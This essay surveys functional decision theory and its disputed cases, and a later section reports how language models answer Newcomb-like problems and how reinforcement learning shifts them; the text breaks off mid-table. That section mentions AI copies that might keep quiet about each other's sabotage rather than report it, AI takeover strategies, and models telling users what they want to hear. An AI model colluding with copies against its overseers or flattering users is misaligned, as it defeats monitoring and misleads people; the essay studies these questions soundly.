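The output of a procedure for a given input is a mathematical fact. If your procedure outputs "one box", then imagining that it outputs "two boxes" is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 add to 3159. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and writers on FDT also use the term "logical counterfactual". Philosophers have no accepted account of which counterpossibles are true, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this lack FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

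It is unclear how much of arithmetic to change when we suppose that the near calculator, working properly, showed 3159. It seemed easy to say what the far calculator would show, but we would also have to decide whether 6288 plus 1049 would be 3160 and whether 3159 minus 1048 would be 6288.

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* is an edited version of the critical report he wrote for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows from it, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. So if your procedure had a different output, the opaque box would both be empty and contain a million dollars.

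Soares has faced this difficulty too, in another paper, written with Fallenstein, that discusses two attempts at a decision theory that uses counterpossibles, one based on diagrams and the other on a search for proofs. To see the danger for a program that searches for proofs, suppose it must choose between $5 and $10 and has proved that it will take the $5. It can then also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in standard logic a conditional with a false "if" clause is true.

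Schwarz raises two further problems. First, an agent who imagines a different output presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the output isn't different. Her probabilities would therefore break the usual rules of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT, but Schwarz thinks the theorem requires those rules to hold. Second, he asks whether the procedure's outputs in other problems change too. If they do, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

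Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs to know only how other people's predictions would change if her procedure's output did, which doesn't require a theory of every counterpossible. People seem to manage this, so workable rules of thumb must exist. The FDT formula takes the diagram of dependencies as given, just as CDT does with a causal diagram.

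The twin prime conjecture is a weaker example than it looks, because nobody knows whether it is true. But an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem is almost certain that her procedure outputs "one box", and she still has to evaluate the alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the comparison with CDT also has limits. Pearl showed how to work out a causal diagram from observations and experiments, but nobody has shown how to do the same for mathematical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

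### Supposing that you are a different kind of agent

Schwarz wonders why FDT needs impossible suppositions. You could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". Even if that is false, it isn't mathematically impossible, since such agents could exist.

Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, although he favours CDT. "My decision procedure outputs two boxes" can be about the particular function you run, whose output could not have been different, or about whatever function you would be running, as "the winner's name" can be about whoever wins. On the second reading, the statement might have been true, because you might have been running another function. Kocurek argues that this is enough to recommend one-boxing, smoking and staying in Damascus. You have to suppose something impossible only if you are certain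 which function you run and hold that fixed.

Few people know their own decision procedure that well, but an AI that can read its source code might. So the problem remains for the agents researchers designed FDT for.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal and rejected it. If you imagine running a different function, they argue, you must also imagine that everyone who predicted your actual function made a different prediction, which brings back the original problem. This objection seems weak in the standard Newcomb's problem. If you had been a different kind of agent when the Predictor examined you, it would have learned that from the examination. The objection has more force in the case of a twin who was not copied from you. If a stranger on the far side of the universe happens to run your procedure, supposing that you were a different kind of agent doesn't change the stranger.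 To get cooperation in that case, FDT seems to need the impossible supposition.

Kocurek thinks that even this version of the problem has a solution. Some theories of counterpossibles add impossible worlds, and others add mathematical facts to causal diagrams. He prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in how you interpret your own words or symbols. You look for an interpretation on which the "if" clause is true, and then check whether the rest is true as well. The theorist describing you can keep using standard logic, so your probabilities still obey the usual rules, which answers Schwarz's worry about incoherence. But Kocurek admits that his approach doesn't yet settle which reinterpretations are reasonable.

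### When are two procedures the same?

Levinstein and Soares say that a full statement of FDT also needs an account of when two algorithms are similar. The forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes the whole problem of logical counterfactuals as working out which processes depend on which others.

Two systems can carry out the same procedure without running identical code. Calculators of different designs can compute the same sum, and a Predictor might work from notes instead of copying your brain. But matching outputs aren't enough. A broken calculator stuck on 7336 gives the right answer to 6288 + 1048, but would show the same number for any other sum. Similarly, if a Predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, its forecasts don't depend on anyone's procedure.

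Two procedures can also give the same output in some situations but not others. A calculator with a four-digit display shows the same totals as an eight-digit one until a total reaches 10,000. Kocurek represents a decision procedure by the values it assigns to options in each situation, but notes that for some purposes we may need to distinguish algorithms that produce the same results.

What you should do can depend on the answer. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the other player runs your procedure with probability d, and that otherwise the two of you are unconnected. Cooperating gains you 1 if you share a procedure and loses you 1 if you don't, whatever an unconnected player does. The expected gain is d − (1 − d) = 2d − 1, so under FDT you should cooperate only if d is above one half. For an exact copy d is 1, but nobody knows how to calculate it for someone who shares your education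 and has read the same books on decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to cases of this kind. Suppose it costs $1,000 to vote, and you will receive $1,000,000 if you and nine other people all vote. If everyone knows that all ten follow CDT, they stay at home unless they already expect the others to vote. Ten FDT agents vote, because each recognises that the others are reasoning the same way. But ten people could all accept FDT and still differ in their beliefs and how carefully they think. Without an account of how similar their reasoning must be, it isn't clear that they are running the same procedure.

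### Attempts to work out the diagram

Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted a general measure for comparing decision theories. In 2026, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* proposed judging a theory by how well people would do if a whole population were made to follow it, perhaps through education. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, personal decision theory, in which you make the choice that your own subjective model predicts would be best for you. Such a measure could help settle which theory performs best, but FDT would still need a way to identify mathematical dependence.

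*Operationalizing FDT* tries to provide a method for drawing diagrams that include a procedure's output, using a test borrowed from ordinary causal diagrams. Suppose that your procedure's output determines the forecast, and the forecast determines what is in the box. Once you know the forecast, you should learn nothing more about the box from the output. The post suggests sketching a diagram by intuition, checking whether your probabilities fit patterns like this, and revising the diagram until they do.

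The test doesn't work for facts you already know. If you are certain of both the output and the forecast, neither can change your probability for the other. The post suggests going back to an earlier state in which you were uncertain, but gives no specific method. Another suggestion is to treat two mathematical facts as related if a proof of one would help you prove the other. A reader objected that this can only detect facts that support each other, because having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove.

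The post concedes that a proper version would eliminate the intuitive sketch. For now, anyone applying FDT has to judge what depends on her procedure before she can use the formula. This is easy enough to judge in the case of a Predictor who has modelled her or a gene she was born with, but much harder in the case of a stranger who merely thinks as she does.

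## Cases in which functional decision theory gives a disputed answer

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that favours one-boxing without giving absurd advice in other problems. Functional decision theory (FDT) achieves this in the smoking lesion problem, where it recommends smoking. Its most disputed answers are in problems where you can already see what a predictor has done.

### Two transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent, and you see $1,000 in the first and $1 million in the second. The Predictor would have put the million there only if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

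Under CDT you should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. EDT gives the same answer, because you can see the million, so your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Under FDT you should take only the box with the million.

This answer comes from the way FDT treats observations. Seeing the million tells you which output of your procedure you are choosing, namely what you do on seeing two full boxes. You then compare the possible outputs by how well each would do on average, counting the cases in which you would have seen an empty box. Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for a 99 percent accurate Predictor. If the second box were empty you would take the $1,000, which does no harm because the Predictor considers only what you would do on seeing the million. The values are:

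One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it looks strange to leave $1,000 behind when you can already see the million. They point out that followers of both CDT and EDT would bind themselves to do so if they had advance notice, and argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to behave as though you had. An evidentialist would also pay for a blindfold, just as she would pay not to be shown what is in the opaque box, while a follower of FDT would have no reason to do so.

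A two-boxer can answer, as in the standard problem, that binding yourself can no longer help once you see the million.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

More people side with FDT in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. She believes your promise and drives you to the city. Should you now pay?

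Under both CDT and EDT you shouldn't, because you are already safe and paying only loses you $1,000. If you know that you follow either theory, you can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave you behind. Under FDT you should pay. Seen from the desert, the average results are:

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Don't pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

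The rescue corresponds to the $1 million in the transparent box, and the fare to the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest that death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, or that cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral.

The moral explanation also helps CDT. Schwarz points out that changing what an agent cares about can make it behave in these useful ways. If breaking your promise would bother you more than losing $1,000, CDT recommends paying, and the driver can see that you will. Schwarz would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care about other people. It would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

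To test the theories against each other, you therefore have to imagine a hitchhiker who doesn't care about the driver or about keeping her word. It is much less obvious that this hitchhiker has a reason to pay.

### XOR blackmail

XOR blackmail is a problem for EDT. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) A letter asking for $1,000 comes only to people who either have no termites and will pay, or have $1,000,000 worth of termite damage and won't.

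In a hypothetical population, 1,000 households would pay on receiving the letter and 1,000 would refuse. In each group, 100 have termites, and the predictor makes no mistakes.

| | Households with termites | Households that get the letter | Total paid to the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 100 | 900 | $900,000 |
| Would refuse | 100 | 100 | $0 |

Among households that get the letter, none of the payers have termites and all of the refusers do. That is why you should pay under EDT. Under CDT, as under FDT, you should refuse. Over all 2,000 households, the payers lose $900 more on average. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* puts the difference at $1,000, because its calculation also charges payers who have termites, although they never get the letter.)

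CDT and FDT give the same advice but disagree about what would have happened if you had paid. Suppose you have termites, get the letter and refuse. Under CDT, if you had paid, you would still have got the letter, so the predictor would have been wrong. Under FDT, you would still have had termites, but you would not have got the letter.

An evidentialist can point out that people who get the letter and pay end up $999,000 better off than those who get it and refuse. To answer this, a defender of FDT has to count everyone the predictor considered, including households that never got a letter. FDT's answers about the transparent boxes and the hitchhiker also depend on counting this way.

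### Death in Damascus

EDT does better in Death in Damascus, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2017) acknowledges. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT at the institute (MIRI). The man can't escape Death in either city, so under both EDT and FDT he should stay and save the cost of the journey.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* puts numbers on the instability of CDT's advice, valuing the man's life at $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo at $1. If he is 90 percent sure that he will stay, CDT values staying at 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing at 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. But as he becomes convinced that he will flee, he has to conclude that Death is in Aleppo, and staying looks better. On Joyce's version of CDT he keeps adjusting until the two options have equal value. With s for the probability that he stays, this happens when

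(1 − s) × $1,000 = s × $1,000 − $1

and therefore when s is 0.5005. He then values each option at $499.50, although he knows that he will die whichever he chooses. Joyce permits either choice, so he may waste a dollar.

Losing a dollar is a small mistake, but CDT does worse in a variation by Levinstein and Soares. In it, travel to Aleppo is free, and the man can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If he dies there, he gets a conversation with the gods that he values at $1,501.

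| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that every standard version of CDT rules out climbing, because it is the worst option in every column. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so he gets $500 if he climbs and nothing otherwise. EDT and FDT both recommend climbing.

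A causal theorist could object that if Death can't be wrong, most of the results in the table are impossible and dominance doesn't apply. This objection doesn't work if Death makes one mistake in a billion, because every result is then possible and climbing still seems by far the best choice. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT gives a bad answer when properly spelled out. Olympus is among the strongest cases against CDT, but it supports EDT as much as FDT.

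### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains the best-known case against FDT. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take, and put the bomb in Left if and only if she expected you to take Right. She wrote in a note that she expected you to take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

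Under CDT and EDT you should pay the $100 and take Right. Under FDT you should take Left. If your procedure outputs "Left" on seeing the bomb, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the bomb out. Let B be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. The average losses are then:

Left: B ÷ 10²⁴

Right: about $100

FDT recommends Left unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. The answer depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. If she made one mistake in a million, FDT would recommend Right to anyone for whom burning to death was worse than losing $100 million.

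MacAskill considers this recommendation much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the act with the best outcome when you are certain what each act would lead to. Here you know that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100, so the principle requires you to choose Right.

Several commenters on the post replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the hitchhiker from paying her driver. Anyone who thinks that even a selfish hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject the principle, but someone who would pay only out of gratitude or honesty can keep it.

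Abram Demski argues that you should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. By those probabilities, people who would take Left almost never see a bomb, and they save $100. He says that objecting to the one unlucky case is like calling a good bet foolish because it lost. MacAskill replies that we shouldn't act on outdated beliefs. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but now know you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski agrees about the sandwich, because the best policy from the start was to choose whichever you turned out to prefer.

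The comparison with a lost bet has a weakness, because a gambler usually can't take back her stake, whereas you can still take Right. A commenter who worked at MIRI gives a closer example. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1. If you lose, you can walk away without paying, but if you win, the predictor pays you only if it expects that you would have paid. People who would pay gain 50 cents a toss on average, while people who would walk away gain nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should walk away once you have lost. Many people would think it reasonable to pay the dollar, and FDT recommends Left for the same reason. The two sides dispute whether that reason still holds when you would lose your life rather than a dollar.

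Other replies depend on what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw no bomb, the predictor learned what you would do in a different situation, and FDT can recommend Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rules out these replies by stating that the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb.

If the simulation did see a bomb, you might be the simulation, in which case taking Left would keep the bomb out of the real box. This is a good reason to take Left only if you already expect to take it. Someone who takes Left almost never sees a real bomb, so if you expect to take Left and see a bomb, you are almost certainly the simulation. But if you expect to take Right, the real person and the simulation both see a bomb, and there is about an even chance that yours is real. Another commenter adds that a simulated person who cared only about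 herself would have no reason to protect the real one.

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares defends the general idea that decisions serve to make bad outcomes impossible. This works well if the predictor can't be wrong, because nobody who would take Left could then ever see the bomb. But MacAskill's predictor can be wrong, and if you are the real person rather than her simulation of you, and are about to take Left, you know that her prediction was wrong.

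*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook how the predictor's forecast depends on your decision procedure. This seems unfair to MacAskill, who explains that dependence when he sets out FDT's reasoning, but thinks the dependence stops mattering once you can see the bomb.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Schwarz makes a similar objection. In his less dramatic example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. You are certain you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers who can predict your response will leave you alone if you would refuse. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In his view, it may be useful to be the kind of person who refuses, but that doesn't make refusing rational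 once the demand has come.

FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is accurate enough. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and exposure would cost you $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 0.09 percent of people who would refuse, refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. If the error rate is above 0.1 percent, it recommends paying. With a demand for $1 and the same cost of exposure, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so in practice FDT would recommend paying, as Schwarz does. Schwarz can still stipulate a more accurate blackmailer, so the disagreement in principle remains.

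Yudkowsky and Soares expect the objection that followers of FDT imagine they can control mathematics and the past. They reply that a causal decision theorist whose choices are physically determined is in a similar position, because only one act was ever possible for her, yet she does well to imagine the others and pick the best. A follower of FDT does the same with the possible outputs of her decision procedure. This is a good answer to the charge of delusion, but it doesn't show that someone holding a blackmail letter should decide what to do by imagining that it was never sent.

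Defenders also say that FDT's followers do better. Schwarz answers that this depends on how you measure it. Among people who have received the threat, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. Over a lifetime, FDT's followers may do better because they receive fewer threats. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the result depends only on what you would do in the problem itself, but they can't yet define these precisely. For example, suppose a game punishes anyone who does what a copy of an FDT agent would do. The punishment seems to depend only on behaviour, but an FDT agent always loses.

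Schwarz also has a case in which he thinks people who follow FDT do worse even over a lifetime. You know that having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he probably wouldn't have had you, so under FDT you should have the child. If you follow CDT instead, you won't have the child and will be much happier.

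A reader of Schwarz's post replied that FDT makes it more likely that you exist. Schwarz says he can't see any statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here. Your existence depended on your father's way of deciding, and your own came too late to affect it. But your choice doesn't cause a twin to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma either, so someone who accepts FDT's reasons for cooperating with a twin needs to explain why the father is different. The most natural explanation is that you already know you exist but don't know what your twin will do.

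### Which predictors count?

MacAskill also argues that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could forecast your choice from where you are from, without modeling your reasoning. Her forecast then doesn't depend on your decision procedure, so under FDT you should take both boxes.

Defenders mostly accept this, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the same answer for a predictor who looks only at eye colour. EDT agrees if you know your own nationality, because your choice then gives you no further evidence about the forecast. So the example is a weak objection to FDT. A predictor who relies on your past choices is harder to classify. *Cheating Death in Damascus* claims that if Death is reliable, his location depends on your procedure no matter how he makes his predictions. But someone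 who looked only at eye colour could be just as reliable in a population where eye colour correlated strongly with choice, so reliability alone can't make his location depend on your procedure.

FDT's advice could also change abruptly. MacAskill imagines a physical process, like the gene in the smoking lesion, that influences both your choice and the contents of the box, and then changes it in tiny steps until it becomes a predictor that reasons about you. At some step FDT must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much. Commenters reply that every theory has switching points. If one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point a penny will make you choose another. The reply is fair if dependence comes in degrees and the value of one-boxing rises smoothly as the process becomes more like a predictor, but nobody has a way of measuring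 those degrees.

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same algorithm in different notation if the sign means the opposite on the foreign one. Whether the Predictor runs your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would likewise depend on how you interpret the Predictor's symbols.

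One commenter replies that two systems need only match in the respects that matter to the problem, just as "one box" and its French translation are the same answer. Demski adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes also needs facts about which computations are happening. But he admits that on most accounts a physical system runs very many algorithms at once, and that a satisfactory account would have to avoid this.

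MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to acts, rules and characters. Defecting against your twin could then be the right act, even though the best kind of person to be is one who cooperates. This explains much of FDT's appeal without recommending that you take the box with the bomb. It also implies that the best kind of person will sometimes act wrongly, which MacAskill accepts and Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

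### One-boxing without taking the bomb

You can take one box in the standard problem and Right in the bomb case without contradicting yourself. An evidentialist does both, because her choice is evidence about what is in an opaque box but not about a bomb she can already see. Isaacs and Levinstein note that cohesive decision theory also agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem. Since one-boxing doesn't commit you to FDT, the bomb case is an objection to FDT and not to one-boxing in general.

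If you reject EDT because of the termite letter, you could try amending FDT so that you still imagine your procedure giving a different output, but hold fixed whatever you have already seen. You would then take one box when it is opaque, both when they are transparent, and Right when Left contains a bomb. But you wouldn't pay the driver, so she would probably leave you in the desert. You would also want to bind or blindfold yourself before meeting transparent boxes, and one of FDT's main attractions was that it made such measures unnecessary.

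If your only reason for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer, Left is much harder to reject. People who would take Left end up richer too, since nearly all of them find no bomb and keep their $100. To accept this argument for one-boxing but not for Left, you have to say that a policy's average results stop mattering once you know what your own result will be. An evidentialist can say this because she judges each act on the evidence she has when she chooses, but Yudkowsky can't, because he thinks you should leave the $1,000 even when you can see the million.

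## What AI systems answer, and what training does to their answers

Few people will meet an accurate predictor or an exact copy of themselves, but AI systems may routinely meet both. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is largely a file of numbers called weights. The company that owns the file can run thousands of copies at once. It can also put the model in the same situation a thousand times and record how often it makes each choice, so it can predict well what the model will do next. If two firms each use an AI agent to negotiate, both agents may be copies of the same model.

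In everyday situations, as in Newcomb's Problem, how well a policy works can depend partly on what others expect. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, at random, and other drivers can't tell which to expect. Careful driving will probably work better, because the car avoids accidents and loses little time. But once many such cars are on the road and all of them drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut them off. Trips then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

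### Would it be bad if AI systems followed CDT?

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks AI systems that follow CDT would cooperate less well, and that others could exploit them with a series of offers that each look acceptable but together lose money. The team makes this argument in an undated funding proposal, Manifund's *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*. It is especially worried about "acausal" dealings, in which agents who have no contact take account of each other's likely choices. It thinks humanity could lose all its resources if these are handled badly.

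The team also thinks the problem is urgent, because an AI that follows CDT will prefer successors that decide similarly, as the self-rewriting agent did. People might also adopt the AI systems' view, since most have never thought about decision theory and find it easier to ask a chatbot than an expert.

The claims about distant agents are very speculative, but the team has a more ordinary example. It would like a model to check whether a recommendation would do harm if every instance of the model gave it. A navigation assistant helps one driver by sending her down a quiet side street, but a million instances giving the same advice would block the street.

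However, people don't always gain when copies cooperate. Suppose a company has two copies of a model check each other's work for sabotage. Each copy does better by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. The company wants both to report, which means defecting against each other, just as police who question two prisoners separately want both to confess. A copy that follows CDT will report the other, whereas one that follows FDT may keep quiet.

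Redwood's team acknowledges that AI companies might deliberately train models towards CDT to make them easier to control, and thinks this could be compatible with its own aims if companies did so only for particular systems. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from August 2026, also suggests that following CDT might make some takeover strategies harder for AI systems plotting against people, but may make those systems more likely to fight "turf wars" with each other inside a company. Thomas Larsen, who helped to fund the Redwood team, called its work "sign uncertain", meaning that even successful research might do more harm than good.

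### What models know and what they favour

The same team wrote DTBench, a test that measures whether a model understands a decision theory separately from whether it agrees with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the test has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked every answer. Random guessing would get 40 percent of the 407 right.

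Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that, as of 10 August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of those 407 questions right, with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, filling in where Fable 5 refused to answer. The funding proposal had described AI systems as bad at decision theory and likely to stay relatively bad at it, but that is no longer true, at least on this test.

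Oesterheld and others reported in December 2024 that more capable models were more likely to one-box. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) that Anthropic found a similar pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, with more capable models tending to view EDT more favourably.

The attitude questions offer only a choice between EDT and CDT, however, and many models prefer something else. In the Kimi note, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked for their favourite decision theory. DTBench would probably count such a model as favouring EDT, because FDT and EDT agree about most of the standard cases. One of its developers says the team would like to add questions about choosing policies without updating on what you have observed, but has other priorities.

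### Seven models and a smaller prize

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal trial from early 2026, looked at whether large language models (LLMs) answer consistently across problems. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a different puzzle, Sleeping Beauty.) In their "personal" answers to Newcomb's problem, ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max all took one box.

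The trial used only a few conversations with each model. The models' stated confidence changed with small differences in wording, and the experimenter suspected that the word "personal" had influenced the answers. Two of the models ran in the experimenter's own accounts, where they might have picked up personal preferences, although anonymous trials gave about the same results. These are good reasons to distrust the confidence figures, but they less easily explain why seven models from seven companies agreed.

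The experimenter then asked whether the models would change their answers if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million. The idea came from the writer Brian Tomasik, who pointed out that someone unsure which theory is right may take one box simply because so much money is at stake. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. The others still chose one, though Gemini was much less confident. Qwen declined to give a personal answer when the experimenter asked it again. The experimenter concluded that models that switch "weren't reasoning from principle".

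That conclusion is mistaken. With a 99 percent accurate Predictor and a prize of $1,001, EDT gives:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both boxes. DeepSeek made this calculation, found that taking one box would be better only at an accuracy above about 99.95 percent, and changed its answer, as a consistent evidentialist should. Grok reached nearly the same figures and still took one box. The experimenter called Grok's answer more principled, but no theory that recommends one-boxing in the original problem recommends it here.

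Claude's answer is easier to defend. It reasoned that one-boxing would get it $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is correct if the Predictor never makes mistakes, and the question didn't say how accurate the Predictor was. Claude also said that if it switched at low stakes, it had never been a principled one-boxer. That is wrong for the same reason as the experimenter's conclusion, because a principled one-boxer considers the size of the prizes.

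A prize of $1,100 would have made a better test. With a 99 percent accurate Predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,089 under EDT and two-boxing $1,011, so EDT still favors one-boxing while CDT favors two-boxing. But someone who was uncertain between the theories, and weighed the values they assign on a common scale, would take one box only if she were at least 93 percent confident in EDT. The result would show whether a model is firmly committed to one-boxing or only hedging.

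The models that answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke, and all but Kimi were very confident. The experimenter thinks one-boxing and smoking together fit FDT best, but notes that a sophisticated evidentialist could smoke too. Since Ahmed recommends both, using the tickle defence, the trial can't distinguish an FDT follower from a careful evidentialist. Parfit's hitchhiker, which the experimenter suggests for a later trial, would be more informative, because FDT recommends paying the driver and EDT doesn't.

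### Why do the models agree?

Models may have learned to one-box by reading much more of LessWrong than of the academic journals. Human raters may also have preferred one-box answers during training because those answers sound cooperative. Or the models may have worked out that one-boxing is correct, which would also explain why more capable models one-box more often.

A commenter on the Kimi note suggests that models give the answers they predict the user wants. Someone who asks a chatbot about functional decision theory probably likes it, since most people who would reject the theory haven't heard of it. This could easily explain which theory a model names as its favourite. It is a less convincing explanation for answers to questions that mention no theory, such as some of DTBench's attitude questions.

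A commenter on the early-2026 trial thinks models one-box because they know that others can predict them. A model's output can be entirely predictable if it runs without randomness. The experimenter replied that companies normally run models with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A tester can then predict only how often the model will give each answer. This randomness has a large effect on what models learn.

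### How a learning program comes to take both boxes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Bell and his co-authors studied programs that estimate how much each act earns and increasingly choose the act with the higher estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability r that the program will take one box, and fills the opaque box with probability r.

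On average, one-boxing then earns 10r and two-boxing earns 10r + 5. Weighted by how often the program chooses each act, its average is 5 + 5r, so it should always take one box and earn 10. But whatever r is, two-boxing earned 5 more than one-boxing in its records, so it takes both boxes more and more often. As it does, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and the program's average falls towards 5.

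Bell and colleagues proved that if a program of this kind keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is the best one available given that policy. One-boxing fails this requirement, as it failed Jeffrey's. Some programs never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the cities with equal probability, and a common type of program can't do that because it always strongly favours one act.

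Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to two-boxing. In the standard problem, the Predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy. A program that played that version many times would average about $990,000 when it took one box and $11,000 when it took both, so it would learn to take one. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because an AI can choose at random, but anyone who has its code can still predict the probability of each choice.

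*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to build programs that evaluate whole policies, and it describes one for simple Newcomb-like problems. Bell and colleagues expected practical systems to keep using standard methods, with additions that detect and correct failures on such problems.

### Training Kimi against its copies

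Their proof is about what a program does, so it leaves open whether a language model that learned to act like a causal theorist would also start to agree with CDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* tested this on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Each of the 32 prompts describes a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair must each hold their price or cut it. Another asks for a haiku, and the score depends only on whether each copy's poem mentions a river. None contains words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem.

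At each step of training, Kimi gave 16 responses to each prompt. Each response's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training made responses more likely if they scored above the average for the 16 and less likely if they scored below it. Half of the prompts used the twin payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0. In the other half, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 instead of 2.

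Take a prompt with the twin payoffs, and suppose 8 of the 16 responses cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) ÷ 15 = −0.07. A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so it scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defecting more likely. The same happens with any other mixture:

| Cooperators among the 16 | Score of a cooperator | Score of a defector | Group average |
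|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
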